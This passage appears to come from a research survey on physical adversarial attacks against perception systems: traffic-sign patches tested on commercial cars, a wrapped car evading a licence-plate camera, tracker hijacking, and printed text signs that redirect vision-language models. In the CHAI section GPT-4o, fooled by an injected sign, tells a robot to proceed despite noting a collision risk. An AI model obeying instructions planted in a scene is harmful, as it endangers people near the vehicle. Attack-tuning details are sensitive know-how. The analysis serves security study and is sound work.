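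The main result reported for AdvScene is a "consistency" of 99.30%, which is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, 45.26% and 45.96%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. AdvScene's rate was 4 percentage points too low for close frontal views and over 17 points too high for frontal views beyond 3 metres. The flat overlay scores 93.54% on the same measure, even though it is wrong by almost 60 points in one bin.

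The mean absolute error, with the eight bins weighted equally, is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for the overlay. AdvScene is still about three times as accurate by this measure, but it no longer looks nearly perfect. Beyond 3 metres it was less accurate than the overlay, and its frontal success rate was 1.7 times the real one. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the overestimate and suggest that errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object is small in the image.

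Even if the printed and rendered patches had the same success rate within a bin, they could succeed from different positions. If the printed patch worked from five of ten positions and the rendered patch from the other five, both would have a success rate of 50%, but their results would differ at every position. The matched photographs would allow a stricter test of how often the two versions give the same result from the same position, but the paper compares only averages.

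The real results also did not show success consistently falling at steeper angles. Within 1 metre, success fell from 62.57% near the front to 0.19% beyond 45 degrees, but at 1 to 3 metres the steepest views had the highest rate in the table, 66.89%. The mixture of objects may explain part of this difference. With only seven scenes, one or two objects could supply most of the photographs for a given distance and angle, and a strong patch on one of them would make that angle look favourable.

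### Mapping the envelope

After this check, Yuan and Zhang applied the method to 87 scenes containing traffic signs. Of these, 59 came from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from many sides, and 28 came from Waymo's driving recordings. They varied nine properties of the view, using 91 values for each property and three slightly different versions of each value. This produced 2,457 views per scene and more than 200,000 in total.

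Even this many views cover only a small part of the envelope. The researchers changed one property at a time and kept the others close to the anchor view, so the results don't show the combined effect of, say, distance and angle. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the nine properties would require a billion views per scene.

The success of targeted attacks on classifiers dropped sharply as the camera moved away from the anchor view. Untargeted and hiding attacks worked over a wider range of views but also weakened farther from the anchor. Zooming in helped up to a point. Larger patches generally succeeded more often, but they too failed at some distances and angles. Round and square patches worked over similar ranges of distance and angle.

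Rolling the camera about its line of sight had little effect. Schack and colleagues, by contrast, found that one of their patches stopped working when they turned it more than 20 degrees about the same axis. They turned only the patch, whereas rolling the camera turns the patch and the object together in the image.

In the driving scenes, the envelopes were lopsided because a sign stands at the side of the road, so the anchor view already shows it at an angle. Moving the camera in one direction, but not the other, makes the angle steeper and may push the sign towards the edge of the image. Two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, also responded differently to the same changes of view, so a patch that works equally well against both from the anchor view can have a different envelope for each.

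The physical check supports these driving results least, because it involved a classifier and no detectors. A car's camera also sees most road signs from more than 3 metres away, the range in which AdvScene overestimated success. Yuan and Zhang restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances, but the driving charts give distance only as a multiple of the anchor distance.

The attacks' success was concentrated around the anchor view partly because each patch was optimised from a single image. Evtimov and colleagues used photographs from many positions to make their stop-sign stickers, and an attacker who did the same might succeed from a wider range of views. The patches were also specific to their scenes. When a patch optimised for a book in one scene was placed on a book in another, its success rate was close to that of no patch.

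### What averaging over views contributes

Yuan and Zhang also tested which parts of EOT widen the range of viewing conditions in which a patch works. Patches made without EOT had almost no success away from the anchor view. Mild simulated changes helped slightly and strong ones helped a great deal, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further improvement. Most of the benefit came from geometric changes, such as rotation, scale and perspective. Simulating only blur or reduced camera quality achieved almost nothing, but patches made with all the changes combined worked over a wider range of distances than patches made with geometric changes alone.

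The test favours geometry, however, because the rendered views varied in geometry but hardly at all in light, blur or noise. Training a patch to withstand bad lighting can't help much if the lighting never gets worse. The same problem affects the finding that restricting a patch to printable colours made little difference. The patches were never printed, so using colours that a printer can't reproduce did not weaken them.

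The road-sign benchmark provides a partial check, since its photographs were taken on streets in real, varied light. Adding random colour changes while optimising a patch against Faster R-CNN barely changed the share of missed or mislabelled signs, which was 15.4% without the changes and 15.5% to 16.1% with them. Adding random noise made no difference either. These results agree with Yuan and Zhang, although the photographs used to make the benchmark's patches may already have contained enough variation in light.

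Hingun and colleagues nevertheless concluded that lighting affects success more than geometry does, which seems to contradict AdvScene, but the two studies made different comparisons. Hingun and colleagues replaced the full perspective adjustment with simpler ones, all of which still put the patch in the right place at roughly the right size. In AdvScene, Yuan and Zhang kept the lighting fixed and moved the camera, which changes the patch's size, shape and position in the image. Neither experiment measured both effects over their full range, so they don't establish which matters more on a real road.

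### Errors caused by viewpoint alone

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for camera positions from which a classifier would mislabel an unaltered object. They reconstructed each object as a neural radiance field, a small network trained on photographs to give the colour and density at every point in space. Because nobody can position a real camera exactly, they looked for a range of neighbouring views that cause errors.

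The researchers first used 100 computer-modelled objects. The classifier ResNet-50 mislabelled 19% of ordinary views and 54% of randomly chosen views, because the permitted range included many unusual angles. The search found a view that ResNet-50 mislabelled for 98 of the 100 reconstructed objects. When the researchers rendered the original models from the same positions, ResNet-50 still mislabelled 91.

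The gap was wider when the search could shift the camera but not rotate it, with 67 errors on the reconstructions and 46 on the originals. A reconstruction can therefore cause errors that the object itself wouldn't, which is also a risk for AdvScene.

Dong and colleagues then filmed eight real objects from close to the views they had found and took 100 frames from each video. ResNet-50 mislabelled seven of the objects in at least 81% of frames, including a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe in every frame. It labelled an orange correctly throughout, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from every side. They also tested 40 classifiers on rendered images from views chosen to fool ResNet-50. Most were right about 70% to 80% of the time on ordinary views, but none exceeded 50% accuracy on the chosen views. A camera passing an object by chance would capture such views much less often.

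Networks may make these errors partly because training photographs seldom show objects from such angles, but the rendered-object study by Madan and colleagues suggests there are other causes. They trained networks on about half a million images spread evenly over a range of camera positions and lighting. The best network still labelled only 82% of new images of the same objects correctly, and small camera movements within the training range caused errors.

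Errors that a model also makes on the clean object count towards a patch's success rate unless researchers subtract them, as they do when calculating attack gain. Rendering makes it easy to run the extra tests on the clean object.

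## Tests on commercial cars and deployed cameras

A commercial car combines a detector with a camera, software that merges detections from successive frames, and rules for when to show a sign on the dashboard. Testing the whole car can show whether an attack changes what the driver sees or what the car does, which testing the detector alone can't. These tests seldom show why an attack works or fails, because researchers can't inspect the software. Most published tests also used only one or two vehicles.

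### Early demonstrations

In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues tested the sign-reading system of one production car on a track in Israel. They used their own classifiers to design about 1,500 altered speed-limit signs, displayed them on a television, and photographed the screen from distances of 7 to 15 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. They kept only signs that fooled a different classifier in more than 90% of the views where it read the clean sign correctly. About 100 signs passed, and the team chose by hand which to print.

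Around 40% of the printed signs, all of which had passed a demanding selection process, fooled the car. Those that worked did so on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour, from different positions in the lane and over several hours of changing daylight. The researchers had initially expected fewer than 5% of their signs to transfer.

Some signs also made the car's sign-reading system freeze for about a minute, which could not happen with a classifier on its own. Morgulis and colleagues counted these freezes as successes. If the system didn't react to a sign at all, they counted the attack as a failure, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

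In 2020, the security company McAfee reported a much simpler attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. A short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the cars' Mobileye camera system read the limit as 85. The cruise control then accelerated towards 85 until the driver braked, according to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020). This test showed how the error affected the car's speed, whereas most later studies only check what the dashboard displays.

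The cars were already out of date when McAfee published the result. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* notes that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. Attempts on newer versions of both cars failed, according to ITPro's *McAfee researchers trick Tesla autopilot with a strip of tape*, and Mobileye told McAfee that its more recent cameras handled these cases. According to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), Mobileye also said that autonomous cars would check camera data against other sources, such as crowd-sourced maps.

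*Signs from above*, from the Cyber@BGU research group at Ben-Gurion University, describes an early example of an appearing attack. A drone projected a fake speed-limit sign onto a building, and a Mobileye device in a Renault Captur alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 kilometres per hour. The device only gives advice and can't control the car. The projection imitated a real sign and didn't use an adversarial pattern, so the test mainly showed that the device would accept a sign in an unlikely place.

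### Four cars and six attacks

In their car tests, Wang and colleagues used more vehicles and repeated every drive. The four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models, came from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the makers, they call the cars C1 to C4 and don't say which model each one is.

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They chose the three published attacks that had worked on unfamiliar models in physical tests: the detector version of RP2, SIB (by Zhao and colleagues), and FTE (by Jia and colleagues, 2022). None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt each attack twice, once using YOLO v5 and once using Faster R-CNN.

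The team drove the cars on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and measured the light to keep it steady. Each drive began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect a clean one, and was at 5 miles per hour, the roof's speed limit. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign before the car passed it. The cars display a speed limit only as they pass the sign, so the team judged attacks on speed limit signs at that moment. The dashboards showed the clean sign in all 15 control drives, so ordinary misses are unlikely to explain the attacks' successes.

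The table compares results on the cars with earlier results. The first column of figures gives the attacks' success rates on unfamiliar models, taken from the original papers. The second gives the share of frames in which the rebuilt attacks fooled six research detectors, and the third gives the share of drives in which they succeeded against the cars.

| Attack | Original papers | Rebuilt, research detectors | Rebuilt, commercial cars |
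|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 10% (3 of 30) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 10% (3 of 30) |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 0% (0 of 30) |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 6.67% (6 of 90) |

The fall from 51.6% to 6.67% comes partly from a change in what counts as a trial. An attack can fool a detector in half of all frames and still fail on every drive. Some of the fall is also unrelated to the cars. The rebuilt FTE nearly matched the original against the model it was made for (98.7% compared with 98.8%), but it was much less successful against other research detectors than the original paper reports. Jia and colleagues had also reported fooling an unnamed commercial car. The researchers behind such earlier tests confirmed to Wang and colleagues that they had tried each attack only once.

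Both successes were on C2's stop-sign function, one with RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB made on YOLO v5. Each method failed there when made on the other model, so neither the attack method nor the source model was enough to predict success. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate of the three in the original papers, yet the version made on Faster R-CNN kept the stop sign off C2's dashboard for the whole approach in all three drives. Finding this weakness required a test on the car, because published transfer rates would not have identified it.

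Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This figure includes every such car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands and none from the fifth. If the untested brand was Toyota, the largest of the five, the four tested brands account for only about 19%. Other models from the same brands may also use different software.

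More repeat drives would have been difficult. Testing a car that recognises both signs required 42 drives, which took more than two hours because the team had to change the signs by hand and circle back each time. Wang and colleagues estimate that 30 drives per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the light would change completely.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks failed so often partly because of how the cars store detected signs in memory. To test this memory, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds. A stored speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, and a stored stop sign stayed on the dashboard until the car reached that point.

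Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for no more than three seconds. These cars instead remember a detected sign until they pass a certain place, however long that takes, a design the researchers call spatial memorization. A hiding attack on such a car therefore fails if the car recognises the sign even briefly during the approach, while an appearing attack may need to succeed only once.

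If memory were the main protection, C1, the one car that didn't remember signs, should have been the easiest to fool.

| Car and sign | Remembers the sign | Attack versions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory can't fully explain why attacks failed, because C1 resisted every attack and the only car that any attack fooled had a memory. Memory may still have helped C3 and C4, but they recognise only speed limits and C1 recognises only stop signs, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of the type of sign.

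The scoring rule also makes C1 a weaker test than it seems. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the dashboard showed the sign at any point before the car passed it, so a single brief detection shown there could defeat an attack on C1 too. The memory experiment tested no delay shorter than 20 seconds, so C1 may also remember signs for a few seconds.

The low speed gave all the cars more time to recognise the sign. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour, but just over three at 35 miles per hour. A car that needs one second to register a sign would therefore have about seven times as many chances at the lower speed. Some of the attacks that failed might succeed at normal speed. Repeating the drives at several speeds would also test the memory explanation, because a hiding attack should succeed more often when the car has fewer chances to recognise the sign.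 However, motion blur could also weaken the pattern at higher speeds.

Differences between the cars' detectors are another plausible cause. Attacks transfer best between similar models, and even C2's own stop-sign and speed-limit functions responded differently. Wang and colleagues suggest that a maker may tune its system for particular signs or set it to avoid false alarms. A system that reports signs only at high confidence would be easier to fool with a hiding attack, which might explain C2's weakness. Stored maps can't explain why the other attacks failed, because no map would have included signs that stood only temporarily on a roof.

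### Fake signs on commercial cars

Memory should help appearing attacks, and one such attack had a high success rate in a later test on commercial cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes DiffSign, which uses an image generator to create pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs but most people don't. The researchers tested imitations of a 5 km/h speed limit sign and a "Children Crossing" sign on two cars from leading brands.

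The team placed the pictures in front of the car or off to the side, and drove past ten times in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. A passenger in the back seat watched the displays. Between drives, they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. The fake sign appeared on the display in 97% of drives overall.

This result is consistent with the memory explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the signs and the attack method also differed from those in the hiding tests. Some of the success could come from the pictures looking like real signs. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took a DiffSign picture for a real sign. The researchers don't report driving the cars past an ordinary picture with similar shapes and colours. That test would have shown how readily these cars detect signs that aren't there.

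An appearing attack may need only one detection to put a fake sign on a car's dashboard, but that detection has to come early enough for the car to act on it. In a driving simulator, DiffSign's fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the earlier attacks tested alongside it never did. The researchers attribute the difference to detection range. In a physical comparison, a detector recognised the DiffSign picture from as far as 30 metres, but the SIB picture from only about 15 metres.

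### A wrapped car and a surveillance camera

There is much less evidence about attacks on deployed surveillance cameras. In August 2026, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Bill Swearingen demonstrated noRecognition, a project that generates patterns meant to stop camera software from recognising people and vehicles. He and the video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a camera from Flock Safety, a company that makes automatic licence-plate readers. TechSpot quotes Swearingen as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car as usual, but its detection software logged nothing.

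In September, Carscoops (2026) reported more mixed results from Donut Media's tests with the Yaris. Without a wrap, the camera detected the car with over 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower confidence by more than 15 points. When the pattern covered only the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too.

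Covering the windows adds more of the pattern but also hides a feature that helps identify a car. A plain wrap over the same areas might have worked equally well, as a random pattern did in the simulated night tests by Phute and colleagues. Without such a control, it is unclear how much the noRecognition pattern contributed.

The published accounts also don't give the number of passes, the car's speed or its distance from the camera. Swearingen ran 31 million tests while developing his patterns, but that number is little help in estimating how often a wrapped car would evade this camera or one with different software. The claims of success come from Swearingen and his partners, and no independent tester appears to have published results. Carscoops points out that people would spot the wrapped car very easily.

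### Signs that give instructions

Some experimental robots and driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Such a model can read words in a scene and treat them as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for short phrases and colour combinations that would make a model choose the action the attacker wanted. Their method needs only the model's answers, so the attacker doesn't have to know how the model works.

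The team tested GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5, both from 2024, on three digital tasks. The model had to choose a safe roof for a drone to land on, find a police car from the air, or decide what a car should do next. For the physical test, a small research robot faced another robot that blocked its path, and the correct decision was to stop. The team put printed signs on the obstacle or beside it and varied the light and positions. The attack succeeded if the model's output was to proceed. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's action. The digital rows use images that the team kept out of the optimisation.

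| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing, digital | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car, digital | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving, digital | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot, printed sign on obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, printed sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

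In the physical tests, the attack gain was 83 to 88 percentage points for GPT-4o and 25 to 37 for InternVL. The gains in the digital driving test were lower, at 80 points for GPT-4o and 18 for InternVL, so printing and photographing the signs doesn't seem to have weakened the attack much. But the two tests used different scenes, and the team had designed the printed signs from photographs of the same robot set-up. The robot was a research vehicle, so these rates don't show how a commercial car would behave.

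In one of these tests, the sign changed GPT-4o's decision even though the model had recognised the obstacle. In its written reasoning, the model described the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but still told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

Readable text should survive some changes of view better than a fine pattern because the letters are larger than the pattern's details. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a letter 10 centimetres tall spans 10 pixels from 10 metres away, while a stripe 5 millimetres wide covers half a pixel. A model also learns to read words in many sizes and typefaces, so a text-based attack doesn't depend on exact pixel values.

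The landing results support this only in part. A sign optimised over several images succeeded against GPT-4o in 72.8% of tests on those images and 71.4% on new ones. When a sign was optimised for a single image, the success rate fell from 84.4% on that image to 48.4% on new ones. Text can therefore be tuned too closely to one image, as a pixel pattern can.

A model can also read a sign and not follow it. In one example, GPT-4o ignored a one-word instruction on a sign but followed it when the team changed the colours. Across the landing tests, phrases in simple colours succeeded 25.5% of the time. This average covers every phrase the search collected, including weak ones, so colour explains only part of the difference from 72.8%.

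Burbano and colleagues also added artificial rain to the new images. GPT-4o's rate stayed at about 72% for landing and fell from 91% to 80% for finding the police car. InternVL's rates rose by about 10 points on both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make text easier to read, so the rise may come from errors the sign didn't cause, but the paper includes no rates for rainy images without a sign to check this against.

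Models that read text better may be easier to attack in this way. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, used text in images to make models switch to a different task. The attack worked 15.8% of the time on GPT-4V, an earlier model, and they found that success required a model to be good at both recognising characters and following instructions. Burbano and colleagues similarly attribute GPT-4o's higher attack success rates on new images to its better text recognition.

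They also tried a conventional adversarial patch on the landing task. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. They tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA, and give no text-sign results for it, so the low rates could be due to the model rather than the type of attack. A fair comparison would test a text sign and a patch of equal size on the same model at increasing, measured distances from the camera. The published physical results don't separate success by distance or angle, so they don't show at what distance or angle a text sign stops working.

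## When partial reliability is enough

An attack that usually fails can still be a threat if one success is enough to do the harm and the attacker can keep trying. An attempt may cost little more than a printed sheet, and the attacker may be able to wait for the right light or pick the right street. Even with a 5% success rate, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once.

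This argument depends on three conditions. One success has to be enough, which it isn't if the attacker must keep fooling a system for several seconds. Each attempt has to have a new chance of succeeding, since repeating an attack that can't work doesn't help. Failures also have to have few consequences for the attacker, which isn't the case if each one alerts a guard or locks an account.

### Any chance or every chance

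Suppose an attacker has m independent chances, each of which succeeds with probability p. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. If the attacker needs every chance to succeed, the probability is p<sup>m</sup>.

| Success rate of each chance | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0% | 0.001% |
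| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |

If attempts are independent, an attack that works 50% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 3% chance of succeeding in all five. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, an attacker must make 59 attempts if each has a 5% chance of working, or 299 if each has a 1% chance. An attacker who needs five successes in a row must have about an 87% success rate per attempt to have a 50% chance of getting them.

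An attacker can raise p by choosing the time and place. If a patch works 90% of the time in morning sun and never otherwise, its average over a day may be low, but an attacker who waits for morning sun succeeds 90% of the time. This helps less against an approaching car, because the attacker can pick the junction and the weather, but the distance still changes as the car nears the sign.

### The rules applied to a road

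If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack has to work throughout the car's approach, while an appearing attack has to work only at some point during it. Wang and colleagues turned both rules into metrics for traffic-sign attacks after testing commercial cars.

They divide the distance d from which a model can detect a clean sign into n equal stretches and measure f<sub>i</sub>, the share of frames in which the attack succeeds in stretch i. A car travelling at speed v that needs time t to detect and store a sign has d/(vt) opportunities to do so, or d/(nvt) per stretch. The metrics for hiding and appearing attacks are

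SysHA = ∏ f<sub>i</sub><sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

SysAA = 1 − ∏ (1 − f<sub>i</sub>)<sup>d/(nvt)</sup>

where ∏ means multiplying over all the stretches. If both attacks have the same success rates and the car has at least one full opportunity, SysAA can't be lower than SysHA, because succeeding everywhere is one way of succeeding somewhere.

The team measured printed stop-sign attacks in 5-metre intervals up to 30 metres. They averaged each metric over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second. The table shows the white-box hiding attacks.

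| Attack | Average share of frames hidden | Share hidden in the weakest stretch | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

Against six other models, where the rebuilt attacks hid the sign in 39.1% of frames, the average SysHA was only 12.6%.

For appearing attacks, by contrast, the per-frame success rate understates SysAA. SIB's appearing attack fooled its own target model in only about a third as many frames as its hiding attack did, yet its SysAA was 87.6%, and 64.2% when transferred to the six other models. Raising an appearing attack's per-frame success rate can therefore add little to its SysAA. For example, adding a second pattern for close range raised another attack's average per-frame success rate from below 70% to above 80%, but its SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

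SysHA has one clear advantage over the average. Beyond 20 metres, YOLO v2 misses even a clean sign, so RP2's success rates there are close to 100%. These rates raise RP2's average but barely change SysHA, which multiplies the success rates from each stretch.

However, the metric is very sensitive to t, the time a car takes to store a sign, and nobody outside the car makers knows its value. The cars stored a sign that was visible for one second, the shortest time the team tested. At 30 miles per hour, the formula gives RP2 a success rate of about 15% if t is one second and about 2% if it is half a second. The published 6.6% is an average over possible values of t, not a prediction for any particular car.

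### Linked chances

Both metrics also treat the stretches as independent, but neighbouring frames share the same light, background and pattern, and nearly the same angle. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe detections at nearby moments as "highly correlated". If an attack either works or fails for a whole drive, extra chances make no difference, and both metrics give p.

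The next table covers the cases in between, assuming that an attack succeeds in half of all frames and that each frame has a fixed probability of repeating the previous frame's result.

| Probability of repeating the last result | At least one success in five frames | Five successes in five frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 90% | 67.2% | 32.8% |
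| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Real detectors seem to fall between the extremes. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that they often detect an object inconsistently across successive frames, even when little has moved. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues use a similar model to feed missed detections to a simulated car. They set the average gap length separately from the overall share of missed frames, because losing an object for one long interval can matter more than the average error.

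The link between frame errors and dangerous sequences can also change with the conditions. *The missing link* (2021), which explains how to argue that a car's perception is safe, therefore allows a different formula for each set of conditions.

Even if an attack's success is perfectly correlated between stretches, it can't hide a sign for the whole approach more often than it hides it in the weakest stretch. If it has to work in every 5-metre stretch, that limit is 10% for RP2 and 3.1% for FTE, so these two attacks would rarely hide a sign throughout an approach, whether or not the stretches are independent. SIB's rate could rise from 45.1% to at most 56.6%. FTE's SysHA of 5.2% is above its 3.1% limit because a car that needs a long time to store a sign covers more than 5 metres per opportunity, and the metric then averages a weak stretch with better ones.

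The results for appearing attacks are less certain. If success were perfectly correlated across stretches, an appearing attack would succeed only as often as it does in its best single stretch, so much of the 87.6% may come from assuming that the stretches are independent.

### Unequal targets

The any-of-m rule also fails when some targets are easier to fool than others. Suppose half of all targets can never be fooled and the attack works on the other half 20% of the time, so the average success rate is 10%. If every target had a 10% chance of being fooled on each try, ten tries would succeed against 65.1% of them. In the mixed population, ten tries succeed against only 44.6%, and more tries can never raise that above 50%.

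In the mixed population, after ten failed attempts on one target, there is a 90% chance that it belongs to the half that can't be fooled. The eleventh attempt then has less than a 2% chance of success instead of 10%.

The all-of-m rule errs in the opposite direction, underestimating the attacker's chance of success. If the attacker needs two successes against the same target, the chance is 2% in the mixed population, compared with 1% under a uniform 10% success rate.

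In the commercial car tests, the chance of success differed between combinations of attack, car and sign. If every combination had shared the overall success rate of 6.67%, about 19% would have succeeded at least once in three runs, but only 6.67% did. More drives with a failed pattern would probably have achieved little, but switching patterns mattered on the one vulnerable car. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker changes whatever made the earlier ones fail, which is hard to identify without access to the system's internals.

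### Object tracking

A driving system usually passes detections to a tracker, which links them across frames and predicts where each object will appear next. The tracker starts tracking an object only after several detections in a row and drops it only after a longer series of misses, so a brief miss doesn't remove the object.

In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), a different team from FTE's, consider a camera that takes 30 frames a second. Following earlier recommendations, they assume that the tracker creates a track after six detections and deletes it after 60 consecutive misses. They conclude that an attack on the detector needs a success rate of over 98%.

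That figure is 59 divided by 60, and it isn't a real threshold, because the longest unbroken run of hidden frames matters more than the average success rate. If frames were independent, an attack with this rate would hide an object for a given run of 60 frames only 36% of the time, and a 90% chance would require a rate of 99.8%. But an attack that hides an object for 60 frames and then fails for 60 frames has a rate of only 50% and still deletes the track.

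*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system with a much shorter limit. Its tracker loses a stopped car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the car in half of all frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given 14 consecutive frames are all misses is 0.006%. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 12.7%, about 2,000 times as high.

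A tracker that treats a detector's misses as independent can also help an attacker. Motro and Ghosh give the example of a well-established track and a detector that normally misses 5% of the time. After three misses in a row, such a tracker calculates a probability of 0.11 that the object exists. A tracker built to assume that misses tend to persist calculates 0.875, so it is more likely to keep reporting a hidden object to the planning software.

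An attacker doesn't need a long run if they can mislead the tracker about an object's movement. In the attack Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking, the detector briefly loses the real object and reports a false one slightly to the side. The tracker registers this as movement and keeps following the false path after the attack stops. With the settings above, the false track can last for two seconds, and the real object can stay untracked for a fifth of a second after the detector finds it again.

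On 20 driving videos, the attack worked nearly every time when it controlled three consecutive frames, while hiding the object worked at most about 25% of the time. One frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much the tracker trusted new detections. The attacks were digital edits to recorded video. A printed patch would have to produce a false box in the right place as the view changed. Jia and colleagues leave physical tests to future work.

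Tracking also offers little protection when errors continue throughout a drive. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) digitally altered simulated driving video to flood two detectors with false objects. For trackers using YOLO v3, a standard tracking score out of 100 fell from 53–56 to 15–17. For those using YOLO v4, it fell to 25–27. A single perturbation applied to every frame was generally less effective, partly because many of the false objects were birds or chairs, which a vehicle tracker can ignore. A printed patch can't alter the whole image this way, so the results show that trackers can't correct such errors, but they don't show that a physical attacker could cause them.

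### Missed signs and missed stops

In 2023, Wang and colleagues also tested whether published stop-sign attacks would make a simulated car run a stop sign. They fed the detection rates from their road videos into a simulation with a tracker, a route planner and vehicle controls. Although the attacks had hidden the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, the car stopped in all ten runs at each of three speeds. It always started tracking the sign early enough to brake in time.

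The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the critical range, which runs from the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign to the point where the car must brake. The table compares the original and redesigned versions. RP2 was tested at 25 mph, and the FTE results are for 35 mph against YOLO v5 and 30 mph against YOLO v3.

| Attack and detector | Frames hidden overall | Frames hidden in the critical range | Runs in which the car failed to stop |
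|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% |
| RP2, YOLO v2, redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v3, redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLO v5, redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 100% |

On YOLO v5, the original RP2 attack hid the stop sign in more frames overall than the redesigned FTE attack, but only FTE made the car run the sign. FTE hid the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres, roughly the braking distance at 35 miles per hour.

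Speed made a large difference. The redesigned FTE attack on YOLO v5 succeeded in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour but in none at 25, and adjusting the pattern further raised the rate at 25 to only 10%. A faster car has to start braking farther from the sign, and these patterns work best at longer distances. This supports the earlier concern that testing commercial cars at 5 miles per hour may have underestimated the attacks.

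The 0% results for the original attacks are less certain than they look, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. The simulation also dropped detections at random within each distance range, which assumes that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The tracker in Baidu's Apollo driving software can drop an object after six misses in a row. One original attack hid the sign in 9.6% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. If those misses were independent, all six frames in a set would be missed less than once in a million sets, but if each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, it would happen in 5.7% of sets.

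The result for stop signs also does not apply to every object. When the team simulated a published attack that uses a patterned T-shirt to hide a pedestrian, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average, even without the redesign. The rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the detector and speed.

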